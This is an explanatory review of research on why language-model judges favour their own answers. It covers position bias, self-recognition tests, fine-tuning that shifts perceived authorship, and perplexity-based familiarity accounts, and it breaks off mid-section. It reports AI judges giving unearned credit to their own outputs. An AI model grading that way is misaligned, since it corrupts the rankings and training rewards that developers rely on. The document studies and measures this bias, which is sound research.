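# Why language-model judges prefer their own answers: experiments that change the style and keep the content

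## The problem: five reasons a judge might choose its own answer

A language-model judge is a large language model (LLM) that grades answers to questions, usually answers written by other language models. It scores each answer or picks the better of two. Developers use judges to rank models on benchmarks, supply the reward signal for training new models, and guide a model as it revises its own drafts. People could do the same grading, but far more slowly. In *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026) ran five models from 2026 as judges and found that a thousand comparisons cost between $0.31 and $7.28, depending on the model. In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) point to hundreds of documented deployments in industry.

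When a laboratory uses its strongest model as the judge and also wants to compare that model with others, the model has to judge its own answers. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023), the paper that established the method of using language models as judges, introduced the term "self-enhancement bias" for a judge's possible tendency to favour its own answers, but it had too little data to show whether the bias existed. Later studies found that many judges choose their own answers more often than the answers deserve. Researchers disagree about why, and the remedy depends on the cause, because a judge that reacts to familiar wording needs different treatment from one that has a mistaken view of the question.

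### Scores, pairs and the order of answers

In scoring, the judge sees one answer and rates it. In *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024) asked for a rating from one to five and averaged the possible ratings, weighting each by the probability the judge assigned to it. If the judge assigned a probability of 0.6 to a four and 0.4 to a five, the score was 4.4.

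In a pairwise comparison, the judge sees two answers labeled A and B and picks the better one. Researchers often read the probabilities behind this verdict too. If the model gives "A" a probability of 0.54 and "B" a probability of 0.36, they rescale the two to sum to one, so answer A gets 0.6. *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri, 2024) compares the judge with human verdicts and uses pairs because people judge more consistently when they can see specific differences between two texts side by side. Most of the rewriting experiments also use pairs.

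A judge comparing two answers may also show position bias, favouring whichever answer comes first or whichever comes second. When Panickssery and colleagues swapped the two texts, GPT-4 reversed its preference in 25% of cases, GPT-3.5 in 58% and Llama 2 in 89%. Newer judges are much steadier. For the 2026 models that Lukassen and colleagues tested, swapping the answers changed at most 6 more verdicts in 100 than repeating the same prompt did, compared with 37 and 21 for two judges from 2024. Some judges still show the bias, though. Across 21 judges, Norman and colleagues found that the first position's share of wins differed from one half by between 0.002 (Gemini 2.5 Pro) and 0.192 (Qwen 3 8B). Qwen 3 8B was also among the most repeatable judges in the study, so a judge can give the same verdict every time and still be biased.

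The usual remedy for position bias is to show the judge every pair in both orders. Suppose a judge adds 0.1 to whichever answer comes first. Its own answer gets 0.7 in first place and 0.5 in second, and the average, 0.6, doesn't depend on the order. Panickssery and colleagues and Wataoka and colleagues average the two scores. *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation* (Mahbub and Feng, 2025) instead keeps a verdict only if it holds in both orders. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) treats contradictory verdicts as a tie, but lets a clear verdict in one order override a tie in the other. The choice of rule matters because discarding unstable verdicts also discards many of the questions on which the judge was unsure, and uncertainty is one of the candidate explanations for self-preference.

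### Self-preference and self-recognition

Self-preference is a judge's tendency to favour answers that the same model generated. Self-recognition is a model's ability to tell its own text from text by others. Panickssery and colleagues, who first reported that models such as GPT-4 show both, use "self" in what they call a prosaic sense, to mean only that the same underlying model produced the text, whether or not the model has any notion of itself. The model receives different prompts as writer and judge, and may behave differently in each role.

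A judge can favor its own answers without being able to recognize them, and the reverse is also possible. A model that writes short answers and rewards short answers as a judge will often choose its own. But it will just as readily choose a short answer from another source, and if an experimenter asks which of two short answers it wrote, it may do no better than chance. A model that opens nearly every answer with the same stock phrase could easily recognize its own text and still judge only by correctness when asked which answer is right.

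In practice, it is hard to measure a model's recognition of its own text separately from its preference for that text. St. Amand, Canavan and colleagues (2026) found in *Self-Generated Text Recognition* that models tend to say they wrote whichever text they rate more highly. A model may therefore do well on a recognition test partly because it prefers its own text.

### Seventy choices out of a hundred

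Suppose a judge compares its own answers with a competitor's on 100 questions, and on each question exactly one of the two answers is right. The judge chooses its own answer 70 times. Three very different judges could produce that total (the numbers are invented):

| | Questions on which its own answer is right | Chose itself when right | Chose itself when wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge A | 70 | 70 of 70 | 0 of 30 | 70 |
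| Judge B | 50 | 50 of 50 | 20 of 50 | 70 |
| Judge C | 70 | 55 of 70 | 15 of 30 | 70 |

Judge A made no mistakes. Judge B gave itself 20 wins it had not earned. Judge C gave itself as many wins as it had right answers, so comparing totals would not reveal its mistakes. It chose half of its own wrong answers and rejected 15 of its right ones.

Chen, Wei and colleagues therefore distinguish legitimate self-preference, where the judge's own answer is objectively better, from harmful self-preference, where the other answer is. To measure the harmful kind, they calculate how often the judge chose its own answer when that answer was wrong and the competitor's was right. Judge A did so 0% of the time, Judge B 40% and Judge C 50%. To measure the legitimate kind, they take the questions with exactly one right answer and calculate how often the judge was correct when it chose its own answer. Judge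 A was correct 100% of the time, Judge B 71% and Judge C 79%.

A judge can score high on both measures because they divide by different totals, and real judges do. On a set of 500 mathematics problems, about 97% of the choices Qwen2.5-72B made in its own favour were correct. But when it was wrong and the competitor was right, it still chose its own answer 86% of the time. A strong model is seldom wrong, so the second figure covers few questions, but those are the ones where a user most needs the judge to notice an error.

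All of this requires a standard of quality from outside the judge, called a gold judgment. The clearest standard is an answer key. For open-ended questions, researchers use human raters or models that took no part in the comparison. *Beyond the Surface* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) used a panel of three such models. Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct preferred its own answers to those of Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct 52.3% of the time, while the Llama model, judging the same pairs, preferred Qwen's answers 50.0% of the time. The panel preferred Qwen's answers 54.5% of the time, so by that standard Qwen had slightly underrated itself. Without the panel's figure, the difference between the two judges would look like mild favouritism by Qwen. The panel is only an approximate standard, since it agreed with human annotators on 74 of 100 sampled pairs.

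A judge may give its own answers higher scores because they are better, just as it may choose them for that reason. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) had ten models pick sets of ready-made story elements and then rate all the sets on a seven-point scale. Kimi K2.6 rated its own sets 1.09 points above those of the other models, the widest gap of the ten, but nearly every other judge also rated Kimi's sets among the best.

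Even with a gold judgment, subtracting a judge's true win rate from its rate of choosing itself can hide a fault. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues, 2026) expresses this difference as unearned credit minus unrecognised merit. For Judge C, each term is 15 points, so the errors cancel and the difference is zero. This is why it is useful to look at the harmful cases separately.

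### Perplexity

One explanation of self-preference depends on how predictable a text is to the judge, and perplexity is the standard measure of that. A language model processes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and at each point it assigns a probability to every possible next token. Hugging Face's *Perplexity of fixed-length models* defines perplexity as the exponential of the average negative log-probability per token:

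perplexity = exp( −(1/n) × [log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log pₙ] )

Here n is the number of tokens, and each p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next, given everything before it. Suppose a four-token answer has probabilities 0.5, 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25. The negative logarithms are 0.69, 0.69, 1.39 and 1.39, and their average is 1.04. The perplexity is the exponential of that average, about 2.8, which is roughly the uncertainty of choosing among 2.8 equally likely tokens at each step. If a rarer synonym replaces one word and changes a 0.5 to 0.01, the average rises to 2.02 and the perplexity to about 7.5.

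The example exaggerates the effect because it has only four tokens. In a 60-token answer with the same starting average, two such replacements raise the perplexity only from 2.8 to about 3.2. The example also ignores that, in a real text, replacing a word changes the probabilities of the words that follow. Perplexity depends on the model as well as the text, so the same sentence can have a low perplexity under one judge and a high one under another. Models also split text into tokens differently, so their raw perplexities are not directly comparable.

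### Five explanations

The simplest reason a judge might choose its own answer is that the answer is better. Chen, Wei and colleagues found that models that did better at a task also chose their own answers more often, with correlations between 0.77 and 0.82 across mathematics, factual questions and programming. Better quality cannot explain the harmful cases if quality means only correctness, but it might if quality also includes things like clear writing, since an answer can be wrong but more clearly written than its competitor.

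Wataoka and colleagues favour the explanation that judges prefer familiar wording. A model writes by choosing tokens to which it assigns high probability, so its own text tends to have low perplexity for it. If judges reward low perplexity, they will prefer their own answers, but they would rate another writer's answer just as highly if its perplexity were equally low.

Authorship does matter if the cause is self-recognition. On this hypothesis, the judge recognises a text as its own from some feature, perhaps a habitual word or a typical layout, and favours it for that reason. Evidence for the hypothesis must show both that the judge recognises its own text and that this recognition affects its verdict.

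Mahbub and Feng add shared belief, which is agreement between the judge's own view of the question and the content of an answer. If a model picked option B when it answered a multiple-choice question, it will probably still favor B as a judge, and it will then choose whichever answer argues for B. If B is wrong, the result counts as harmful self-preference, although the judge would have backed the same mistake from any other model. It isn't obvious that this tendency should be removed entirely. A judge has to use some view of what is correct, and Mahbub and Feng point out that a complete cure would require it to reach verdicts independently of that view.

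The last possibility is that the judge is guessing. A model that failed a question may also be unable to tell a right answer from a wrong one. If it then picks at random, it will choose its own wrong answer half the time, and the harmful measure will be 50% even for a judge with no favouritism. Roytburg and colleagues raised this objection, and they attribute most of the self-preference in earlier studies to guessing.

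Several of these causes may act at once, in different proportions for different judges. To separate them, experimenters change the wording of the answers in three main ways and check whether the judge's choices change. Synonym replacement swaps a few words in the judge's own answer for synonyms. In judge paraphrasing, the judge rewords the competitor's answer so that both answers are in the judge's style. In common-style rewriting, a third model rewrites both answers in one new style. For each explanation, the table gives the predicted effect on how often the judge chooses its own answer, assuming that explanation acts alone and the rewrite doesn't change quality.

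| Cause | (a) Judge's answer slightly reworded | (b) Competitor's answer in the judge's style | (c) Both answers in a third style |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better quality | No change | No change | No change |
| Familiar wording | Slight fall | Fall | Fall |
| Self-recognition | Fall, if word choice is the cue | Fall, if style is the cue | Fall, if style is the cue |
| Shared belief | No change | No fall, perhaps a rise | No fall, perhaps a rise |
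| Guessing | No change | No change | No change |

Under shared belief, self-preference may rise after a rewrite because differences in style can pull a judge away from the answer it agrees with, for instance when the competitor's answer is more fluent. Once both answers read alike, agreement decides more of the cases. The entries for guessing assume a judge that picks at random. A judge that follows a shallow rule when it can't tell which answer is better, such as choosing the longer one, could react to a rewrite that changes length.

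Three of the five rows predict little or no change in the judge's preference after a rewrite. A rewrite can therefore show that style matters, but if the preference stays the same, we can't tell whether the judge is right to prefer its own answer, sticking to a wrong one, or guessing. Separating these cases takes gold judgments, to account for quality, and a matched wrong answer, to test for guessing. A matched wrong answer is another model's failed answer to the same question, used in place of the judge's own.

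Familiar wording and self-recognition are hard to separate because both predict that self-preference will fall when the style changes. The size of the fall helps a little. Replacing two words with synonyms in a 60-token answer barely changes its perplexity, so a large fall would be hard to explain by predictability, though not impossible, since nobody knows in advance how steeply a given judge's verdicts depend on perplexity. A more direct check is to ask the judge separately which answer it wrote, before and after the rewrite. But a judge might recognise its answer by the opinion in it. Changing the style would then not hide the author, and recognition would look almost exactly like shared belief.

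### When a rewrite is informative

The table is valid only if the rewrite leaves quality unchanged. A simple model from Chen, Wang and colleagues shows why. In their model, the score a judge gives an answer is the answer's true quality plus the judge's bias towards it. The judge then chooses its own answer with probability σ(δ + b), where δ is the quality of its own answer minus that of the competitor's, b is the bias, and σ is the logistic function, which converts any number into a probability and zero into one half.

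If two answers are equally good and the judge has a bias of 0.8 toward its own, it chooses its own 69% of the time. A rewrite can lower that rate to 50% by removing the bias without changing quality, or by making the judge's answer worse by 0.8 without changing the bias. The judge becomes fairer only in the first case, so the lower rate alone doesn't show that the bias has shrunk.

This kind of damage is easy to do by accident. A synonym may be slightly wrong in context or make a sentence clumsy. A paraphrase may drop the detail that made an argument convincing, or improve an answer that was badly worded. When the judge paraphrases the competitor's answer, a poor paraphrase gives it a good reason to prefer its own answer more strongly, while an improved one may hide a real bias.

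Lukassen and colleagues ran into this problem in a related experiment, which used rewrites in a cheerful, sad, angry or fearful tone. Some rewrites reversed the verdict of almost every judge and others of almost none, and the item being judged accounted for 90% of the variation among the LLM judges. Either those items are hard for any model, or the rewrites changed more than the tone. The researchers conclude that only human judgments of the same texts could show which explanation is right. They also found that, on one set of questions, the 2026 models repeated between 91% and 98% of their verdicts when they were given the identical prompt a second time, so some reversals after a rewrite would have happened without it.

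Experimenters can check in several ways whether restyling has damaged an answer. With computer code, they can run the original and restyled programs on the same tests and discard any pair whose outputs differ. With prose, they can ask people to compare the two versions without telling them which is the original. They can also measure how much the same rewrite changes the choices of third-party judges, models that wrote neither answer. Suppose synonym replacement lowers a judge's rate of choosing its own answer from 70% to 58%, and lowers the rate at which third-party judges choose that same answer from 55% to 52%. Lost quality would then account for about 3 of the 12 percentage points, and the other 9 would have something to do with the judge being the author.

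The subtraction assumes that both kinds of judge are equally sensitive to clumsy wording, which may be false if one is a much stronger model than the other. It also doesn't rule out familiarity as the explanation. The original wording was more predictable to the model that wrote it than to other judges, so rewording the text reduced its familiarity more for that model, whether or not the model recognised the text as its own.

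## Tests of self-recognition, and training that strengthens it

The self-recognition hypothesis comes from Panickssery and colleagues, who tested it on news summaries. They drew 1,000 articles each from XSUM, which pairs every article with a one-sentence human-written summary, and CNN/DailyMail, which pairs every article with three or four short highlights. GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and a small version of Llama 2 summarised the same articles. The researchers matched the punctuation and capitalisation of these summaries to the human ones, which removed one easy clue to who wrote them.

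Each model then received pairs containing its own summary and one by a person or another model. One prompt asked which summary it had written, and another asked which it preferred. GPT-4 identified its own summary 73.5% of the time, while GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 stayed close to chance overall. All three were best at identifying their own summaries when the other was by a person, and Llama 2 could not distinguish its summaries from those of the two GPT models. When the prompt contained only one summary, the models tended to give the same answer regardless of who wrote it. GPT-4 answered "no" to almost all summaries, including its own, and GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 answered "yes" to most.

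### Raising recognition by fine-tuning

To find out whether recognition affects preference, the researchers changed how well a model recognized its own summaries and measured how strongly it preferred them. They did this by fine-tuning, which is further training of a finished model on a small set of examples. Each example contained an article, two summaries and a label showing which summary the model had written. The examples came from 500 articles, and the researchers kept another 500 for testing. None of the training examples included a question about quality.

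The table gives the average probability that GPT-4 and several versions of GPT-3.5 assigned to their own summaries. Chance is 0.5, and "CNN" stands for CNN/DailyMail.

| Judge | Recognition, XSUM | Preference, XSUM | Recognition, CNN | Preference, CNN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, no extra training | 0.672 | 0.705 | 0.747 | 0.912 |
| GPT-3.5, no extra training | 0.535 | 0.582 | 0.481 | 0.431 |
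| GPT-3.5, recognition training on XSUM | 0.896 | 0.898 | 0.738 | 0.750 |
| GPT-3.5, recognition training on CNN | 0.764 | 0.787 | 0.959 | 0.970 |
| GPT-3.5, trained on CNN to pick the longer summary | 0.574 | 0.572 | 0.169 | 0.188 |
| GPT-3.5, trained on CNN to pick the summary with more vowels | 0.608 | 0.586 | 0.176 | 0.171 |

Training GPT-3.5 to recognize its own CNN/DailyMail summaries nearly doubled its recognition score on that dataset, and its preference for its own summaries rose by as much. Much of the gain carried over to XSUM, so the model had learned more than features specific to CNN/DailyMail. Llama 2's results were less consistent. The paper reports that both models exceeded 90% accuracy after training, but in its detailed scores, the Llama 2 trained on XSUM reached only 0.454 on XSUM and 0.793 on CNN/DailyMail.

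Fine-tuning might also have made the models write better summaries, which would by itself raise both scores. Panickssery and colleagues checked this by having judges compare summaries from before and after the training. Excluding some runs that damaged the writing, the new summaries scored 0.46 on average, slightly worse than the old ones.

The last two rows of the table come from control runs, which trained models on tasks unrelated to authorship. Other controls trained a model to judge readability, answer at random, or always answer "1". When the researchers plotted preference against recognition, the control models fell on the same straight line as the models trained on recognition. They took this as evidence that fine-tuning in general had not created the link between preference and recognition.

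The control runs also support the possibility that recognition and preference could move together even if neither causes the other. GPT-3.5 trained to pick the longer summary scored 0.169 when asked which summary it wrote and 0.188 when asked which it preferred, though it was trained on neither question. All of these prompts have the same layout and require the answer "1" or "2", so a fine-tuned model may keep choosing the kind of text it learned to choose, whatever the question.

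Panickssery and colleagues offer a partial defence in their preprint. They argue that if a model recognises its own work by its length, then length is the means of recognition and not a rival explanation, so a control that trains on length should change both scores. That is reasonable for a cue the model really uses to identify itself, but the control runs alone can't show that it uses length to do so.

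This objection doesn't apply to the untrained models. Before any fine-tuning, GPT-3.5's confidence that it wrote a summary already had a rank correlation of 0.41 with its preference for that summary on individual pairs from XSUM, where 0 means no relation and 1 means identical ordering. However, a good summary could raise both the confidence and the preference.

### Quality and swapped labels

To see whether the models had good reason to prefer their own summaries, Panickssery and colleagues hired 20 annotators to compare summaries of 100 articles. The annotators chose GPT-4's summary over GPT-3.5's 57% of the time and over Llama 2's 63% of the time, and they chose GPT-3.5's over Llama 2's 58% of the time. GPT-4's preference for its own summaries was much stronger than these margins justify. The models' choices also conflict. If one model chooses its own summary in 70% of pairs and the other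 chooses its own in 50%, then in at least 20% of the pairs both choose their own, and they can't both be right.

These results show that some of the preference was excessive, but not which choices were mistaken. A 57% win rate across a set of summaries doesn't show which of two particular summaries is better. The researchers acknowledged that they therefore couldn't separate legitimate from harmful self-preference, or check whether recognition mattered most in the harmful cases. They claimed that models which are better at recognition show more self-preference, and they distinguished this from the narrower claim that a judge prefers a particular text because it recognises that text. To test the narrower claim, they suggested paraphrasing the judge's text to make it harder to recognise, and later experimenters did this.

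They ran one experiment that needed no training. In the preference prompt, they named the author after each summary, sometimes correctly and sometimes with the two names swapped. On XSUM, GPT-4 gave its own summary a score of 0.73 under correct labels and 0.32 under swapped ones, so it favoured the rival summary when that summary carried its name. GPT-3.5's score fell from 0.61 to 0.46. On CNN/DailyMail, the swap lowered GPT-4's score only from 0.94 to 0.89. Llama 2's scores barely changed on either collection.

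A label can evidently change a judge's verdict, at least when the texts themselves don't settle it. But the label tells the judge who wrote a text, which it would otherwise have to work out. Chae and colleagues, who tested labels on recent models, regard being told and working it out as broadly equivalent, but a judge that favours a text labelled as its own may still be unable to recognise that text without the label.

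### Why other tests found little or no recognition

A few months after the preprint, Davidson, Surkov and colleagues (2024) reported in *Self-Recognition in Language Models* that models do not generally recognise their own text. They adapted the security questions that banks use to identify customers. Ten models wrote questions whose answers should reveal whether the answerer was the same model. All ten then answered a sample of these questions without being told their purpose. The researchers removed answers that named a model or its maker, then asked each model to pick its own answer from a set of two, three or five.

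When asked which of two answers it had written, Claude 3 Opus picked its own over GPT-3.5's about 88% of the time, while GPT-3.5 picked its own over Claude's only about 30% of the time. A model that could not tell the answers apart would score 50%, so GPT-3.5 was distinguishing between them but usually picking the wrong one as its own. Across the ten models, the weaker ones regularly picked stronger models' answers as their own, and the order of preference resembled public leaderboard rankings. The pattern was much the same when the researchers asked each model which answer it preferred.

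St. Amand and colleagues use the term "quality heuristic" for this habit of claiming whichever text seems better. It gives strong models good recognition scores and weak models poor ones, even if neither can recognize its own style. Davidson and colleagues suggest that the habit comes from training on human preferences, which teaches models to aim for the best available answer and so to identify the best answer as their own.

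Some models also had habits that made their own answers easier for them to recognize. Llama 3 70B often opened with a compliment or excitement about the question. It picked out its own answers 67% of the time when they had no such opening, 80% when they had one, and 88% when they included a refusal. Openings and refusals made almost no difference for Command R+, which scored 37% on answers with neither.

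Bai, Shrivastava and colleagues (2025) got an even more negative result in *Know Thyself?*, where they showed models one text at a time. Ten models each wrote 100 short texts and 100 longer ones, and every model said whether it had written each text. Average accuracy was 82.1% on the short texts and 72.3% on the longer ones. Since nine texts in ten came from other models, a model that always answered "no" would have scored 90%.

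That standard is severe and can hide some real ability. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model says "yes" to 40% of its own texts and 20% of everyone else's, so it is twice as likely to claim a text if it wrote it. If a tenth of the texts are its own, its accuracy is 0.1 × 40% + 0.9 × 80%, or 76%, well short of the 90% it would get by always saying "no". If its own texts and the others' each counted for half, it would score (40% + 80%) / 2, or 60%, modestly better than the 50% it would get by always giving the same answer.

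Bai and colleagues also asked the models to name the author from a list of all ten, and accuracy was about 10%, no better than random guessing. On the longer texts, 97.7% of the guesses named a GPT or Claude model, though those models had written only 40% of the texts. In their written reasoning, several models associated these families with high-quality prose. In one yes-or-no case, GPT-5 instead explained its "no" by saying that it is unwise to claim authorship without being certain. Such a reply reflects the model's caution as well as its ability to recognise text.

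Bai and colleagues infer from these failures that recognition is not the main cause of self-preference, and that familiar stylistic patterns are a more plausible cause. This inference assumes that asking a model directly reveals whatever recognition it has.

In *From Simulation to Enaction*, G. and Lindsey (2026) gave five chat models replies to the same 20 prompts and measured how widely each model spread its predictions over possible next tokens. Every model's predictions were most concentrated when it was reading its own text. The base version of Llama 3.1 70B, which had not been trained as an assistant, showed no such effect. When the researchers asked models directly whether someone had inserted text into their replies, they often answered correctly, but they relied on a different internal mechanism. A text may therefore affect a model differently because the model wrote it, even if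 the model misidentifies the author when asked. However, G. and Lindsey trace part of the effect to how surprising the preceding tokens are, so what they call implicit recognition is hard to separate from familiarity with the wording.

It also matters who wrote the text that a model has to tell apart from its own. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) mentions another study, by Laine and colleagues, in which the other text was by a person and some models were clearly above chance while others were not. Panickssery and colleagues also got their highest scores with human text, whereas Davidson and colleagues and Bai and colleagues used only text by other models.

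*Inspection and Control of Self-Generated-Text Recognition Ability in Llama3-8b-Instruct* (Ackerman and Panickssery, 2024) shows this contrast most clearly. At first, Llama3-8b-Instruct could tell its own texts from those of people and, on most of the collections, from those of other models. But it was using length as a cue, since its texts were usually longer. When the researchers trimmed all texts to the same length, the model lost most of its ability to tell its texts from those of other chat models, though it could still tell them from human writing. A chat model might manage the latter just by noticing that a text sounds like a chatbot.

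Even so, Ackerman and Panickssery argue that the model had learned something about its own output. The version without chat training failed the task. Perplexity didn't explain the answers. Its correlation with them never exceeded 0.16, and in most cases the model would have done better by always picking the more predictable text as its own. So a model's answers about which text it wrote may not depend on familiarity, even if familiarity influences its quality judgments.

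### The quality heuristic across 21 models

St. Amand and colleagues ran the competing test formats on the same models. Their full set had 21 models from seven developers. They ran three of the models both with and without step-by-step reasoning, which made 24 versions in all. The texts came from four kinds of task: summarising how-to articles, open-ended conversation, answering sensitive questions, and programming. A model saw either two texts, one of them its own, or a single text. In the single-text format, they told the model in the prompt that half of the texts were its own. They weighted its own texts and the others equally in the score, so a model that always answered "no" scored 50%.

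Models were more accurate, and their scores varied more, when shown pairs of texts rather than single texts. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1 identified their own text in about 80% or more of pairs on all four tasks, while Llama 3.1 8B and Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite fell below chance on several. With single texts, most models' accuracy moved towards 50%. Gemini 2.5 Pro dropped from first place to eighth, but GPT-4.1 did well in both formats. A researcher who tested only Gemini 2.5 Pro could therefore report strong self-recognition or almost none, depending on the format.

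To measure the quality heuristic, the researchers took their standard of quality from Arena, a public leaderboard that rates models by having people vote between the answers of two of them. The bigger a judge's lead over the other author in these ratings, the more often it identified its own text. Within a given judge and task, the rating gap accounted for between 23% and 34% of the variation in accuracy (R² of 0.23 to 0.34), depending on the format. They fitted a straight line to the results:

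accuracy = a + b × (judge's rating − other author's rating)

Here a is the expected accuracy when the two ratings are equal, and b is the change in accuracy for each point the judge is rated above the other model. In the main pairwise format, a averaged 0.599 and accuracy rose by about 0.15 for every 100 points. An average judge should therefore identify its own text about 75% of the time against a model rated 100 points lower, and about 45% of the time against one rated 100 points higher. This reproduces Davidson and colleagues' odd result that weak models did worse than chance.

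The researchers repeated the test with a nearly identical prompt that asked which text was of higher quality. In pairwise comparisons, the models and tasks with high recognition scores also had high preference scores, with R² between 0.61 and 0.89 depending on the task. This correlation could arise because models prefer text they recognise, as Panickssery and colleagues proposed, or because they claim to have written text they prefer. The Arena result supports the second explanation for at least part of the effect, because a judge's ability to recognise its own text can't influence how people vote on a leaderboard.

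With single texts, the correlation between recognition and preference was weaker and far less consistent, with R² from 0.04 to 0.75. Both scores moved closer to 50% in this format, which left less variation to correlate. The rating gap still explained a similar share of the remaining variation, so the weaker correlation doesn't show that the quality heuristic disappears.

Self-preference also depends on the format. In *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) compared pairwise judging with formats in which the judge sees one answer and either scores it or checks it against a list of requirements. They found much more self-preference in pairwise judging, and suggest that seeing two answers together makes it easier for a judge to identify its own. Easier recognition would explain the difference, but so would a mild preference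 for one style that decides the outcome only when the judge has to choose.

### Above chance at equal ratings

A judge that relied only on the quality heuristic should score 50% against an equally good rival. St. Amand and colleagues found that 21 of the 23 judges with Arena ratings had a fitted accuracy above 50% at equal ratings in the main pairwise format. For 17 of them, the whole 95% confidence interval was above 50%. Fitted accuracy ranged from 44.0% for Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite to 78.4% for Qwen 3.0 80B, with Claude Opus 4.1 at 72.2% and GPT-4.1 at 53.0%. With single texts, 19 of the 23 judges were above 50%, but the average was only 54.0%.

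The researchers see this remainder as a sign that recognition goes beyond judging quality. It does go beyond quality as people rate it, but a judge's preferences may differ from people's. A judge that cannot detect authorship might always label the text it prefers as its own. If familiar wording leads it to prefer its own text in 60% of pairs against an equally rated rival, it will score 60% on recognition, close to the average that St. Amand and colleagues found.

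Arena ratings also average over many kinds of question, so two models with equal ratings can differ on a particular task. The study did not control for the length or correctness of the answers. When the researchers compared only models within 20 rating points of each other, some still recognised their own text, but few comparisons remained, and many of those were between models from the same developer.

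The quality heuristic does not fully explain the results for at least some models, including GPT-4.1. At equal ratings, GPT-4.1's fitted accuracy was higher with single texts (0.601) than with pairs (0.530), the reverse of the usual pattern. St. Amand and colleagues found no clear confound for the improvement on conversational answers.

### Training a model to claim another model's text

Correlations could not show the direction of influence, so St. Amand and colleagues returned to fine-tuning, with a variation that Panickssery and colleagues had not tried. They began with the ordinary version, in which three small models (Llama 3.1 8B, GPT-OSS 20B and Qwen 3.0 30B) learned to pick out their own text from about 100 examples per task. Each model then ranked its own answers among those of other models on AlpacaEval 2.0, a benchmark of 805 varied instructions.

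After training on pairs of conversational answers, GPT-OSS ranked its own answers an average of 0.76 places higher, and Qwen ranked its own 0.45 places higher. Training on single texts had smaller effects: 0.14 places for GPT-OSS and 0.37 for Qwen. Training on other tasks, or with the texts placed in the model's own earlier conversation turns, gave weaker and less consistent results.

By contrast, Llama ranked its own answers lower after five of the seven kinds of training. But when it chose the better of two answers, the share of times it picked its own rose by an average of 31 percentage points. The researchers think the decline in the rankings may be noise, or that Llama, the smallest model, could not carry its preference between two answers over to a longer ranking.

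A rise in self-preference after such training has at least two explanations. The model may favour text because it now identifies that text as its own. Or the training may have sharpened its eye for style in general, and so strengthened a taste it already had. To separate these, the researchers redirected the training:

1. They took GPT-OSS 20B and used Qwen 3.0 30B as the target.
2. They asked GPT-OSS which text it had written, but marked Qwen's text as the correct answer.
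3. They repeated this over the training examples until GPT-OSS tended to claim Qwen's text.
4. They had GPT-OSS rank answers on AlpacaEval, and compared its ranking of Qwen's answers with the one it gave before training.

After being trained to claim Qwen's text as its own, GPT-OSS ranked Qwen's answers 1.14 places higher. The researchers also trained Qwen to claim text by GPT-OSS 120B, a larger model, because Qwen could too easily tell the 20B model's text from its own. Qwen then ranked the 120B model's answers 0.33 places higher. Both judges came to favour the text they had learned to claim, although another model had written it.

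St. Amand and colleagues argue that this suggests perceived authorship drives the preference. If a model prefers the text it identifies as its own, changing which text it identifies that way should change its preference. They reason that if the original training had only improved the model's ability to recognise style, nothing would have caused it to start favouring Qwen.

The result is evidence against a general improvement in stylistic judgment, but much weaker evidence against a trained preference for one particular style. Every training example rewarded GPT-OSS for choosing the text that read like Qwen's. With enough such practice, a model might keep choosing that style when asked about quality, without any belief about who wrote each text. The control runs of Panickssery and colleagues make this a serious possibility, since training GPT-3.5 to choose longer summaries changed its answers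 about both authorship and preference by nearly the same amount.

The transfer results partly support two interpretations: that the models learned a habit tied to one format, or that they learned something more general. The effects were largest when the training resembled the judging task, and Llama's new preference appeared in pairs but not in rankings, as we would expect if the habit were tied to a format. But GPT-OSS and Qwen learned from choices between two texts and then changed their rankings of many, so they had learned more than a way of answering one kind of prompt.

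A further control could show whether the shift came from telling the model that the text was its own. The same model could train on the same texts with the same correct answers, but with a prompt that asked which text came from "author A" and didn't mention the model itself. If its rankings still shifted towards Qwen by about 1.14 places, telling it that the text was its own would have added nothing. A much smaller shift would mean that this information had caused most of the original effect.

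## Perplexity studies: do judges favour whatever wording they find predictable?

Training a model to claim a text as its own can make it favour that text, but most judges have had no such training, and many recognise their own writing poorly. Under the familiarity account, they could still favour their own writing just because its wording is predictable to them. Researchers test this by measuring how closely verdicts follow perplexity, and whether authorship still matters when texts are equally predictable to the judge.

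### A preference for predictable text

Two studies from 2024 found that judges overrate predictable text, though neither compared a judge's own answers with those of other models. *Likelihood-based Mitigation of Evaluation Bias in Large Language Models* (2024) measured the gap between a judge's score and a human score for each text, then correlated it with the probability a model gave the text. The tasks were turning data into sentences and correcting grammar. Judges built on GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 13B overrated probable sentences and underrated improbable ones, even when the sentences were correct.

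Stureborg, Alikaniotis and Suhara (2024), in *Large Language Models are Inconsistent and Biased Evaluators*, had GPT-4 grade news summaries that experts had already rated from one to five. They averaged the perplexity of the summaries at each rating. For coherence, average perplexity fell from 8.15 among the summaries GPT-4 rated two to 5.34 among those it rated five. When the summaries were grouped by the experts' ratings instead, it fell only from 6.80 to 6.36.

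GPT-4 also gave higher ratings to summaries of predictable articles, although it was supposed to judge only the summaries. The experts' ratings showed no such trend, so predictable articles probably did not lead to better summaries. The perplexities came from an older OpenAI model, text-davinci-003, and may differ from GPT-4's own. Stureborg and colleagues proposed treating self-enhancement bias as part of a broader "familiarity bias".

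Later in 2024, Wataoka and colleagues developed this suggestion into a full account of self-preference. They measured how strongly each judge favoured its own answers, compared with human voters, then checked whether perplexity could explain that preference.

### GPT-4 against the human vote

Their data were 33,000 conversations from Chatbot Arena, each with a human vote on two models' answers. Eight models that had written some of the answers also served as judges. To measure bias, the researchers borrowed a rule called equal opportunity from the study of fair classifiers. It requires a classifier to identify deserving members of two groups at equal rates. Here the deserving answers are those that people preferred, and the two groups are the judge's own answers and everyone else's:

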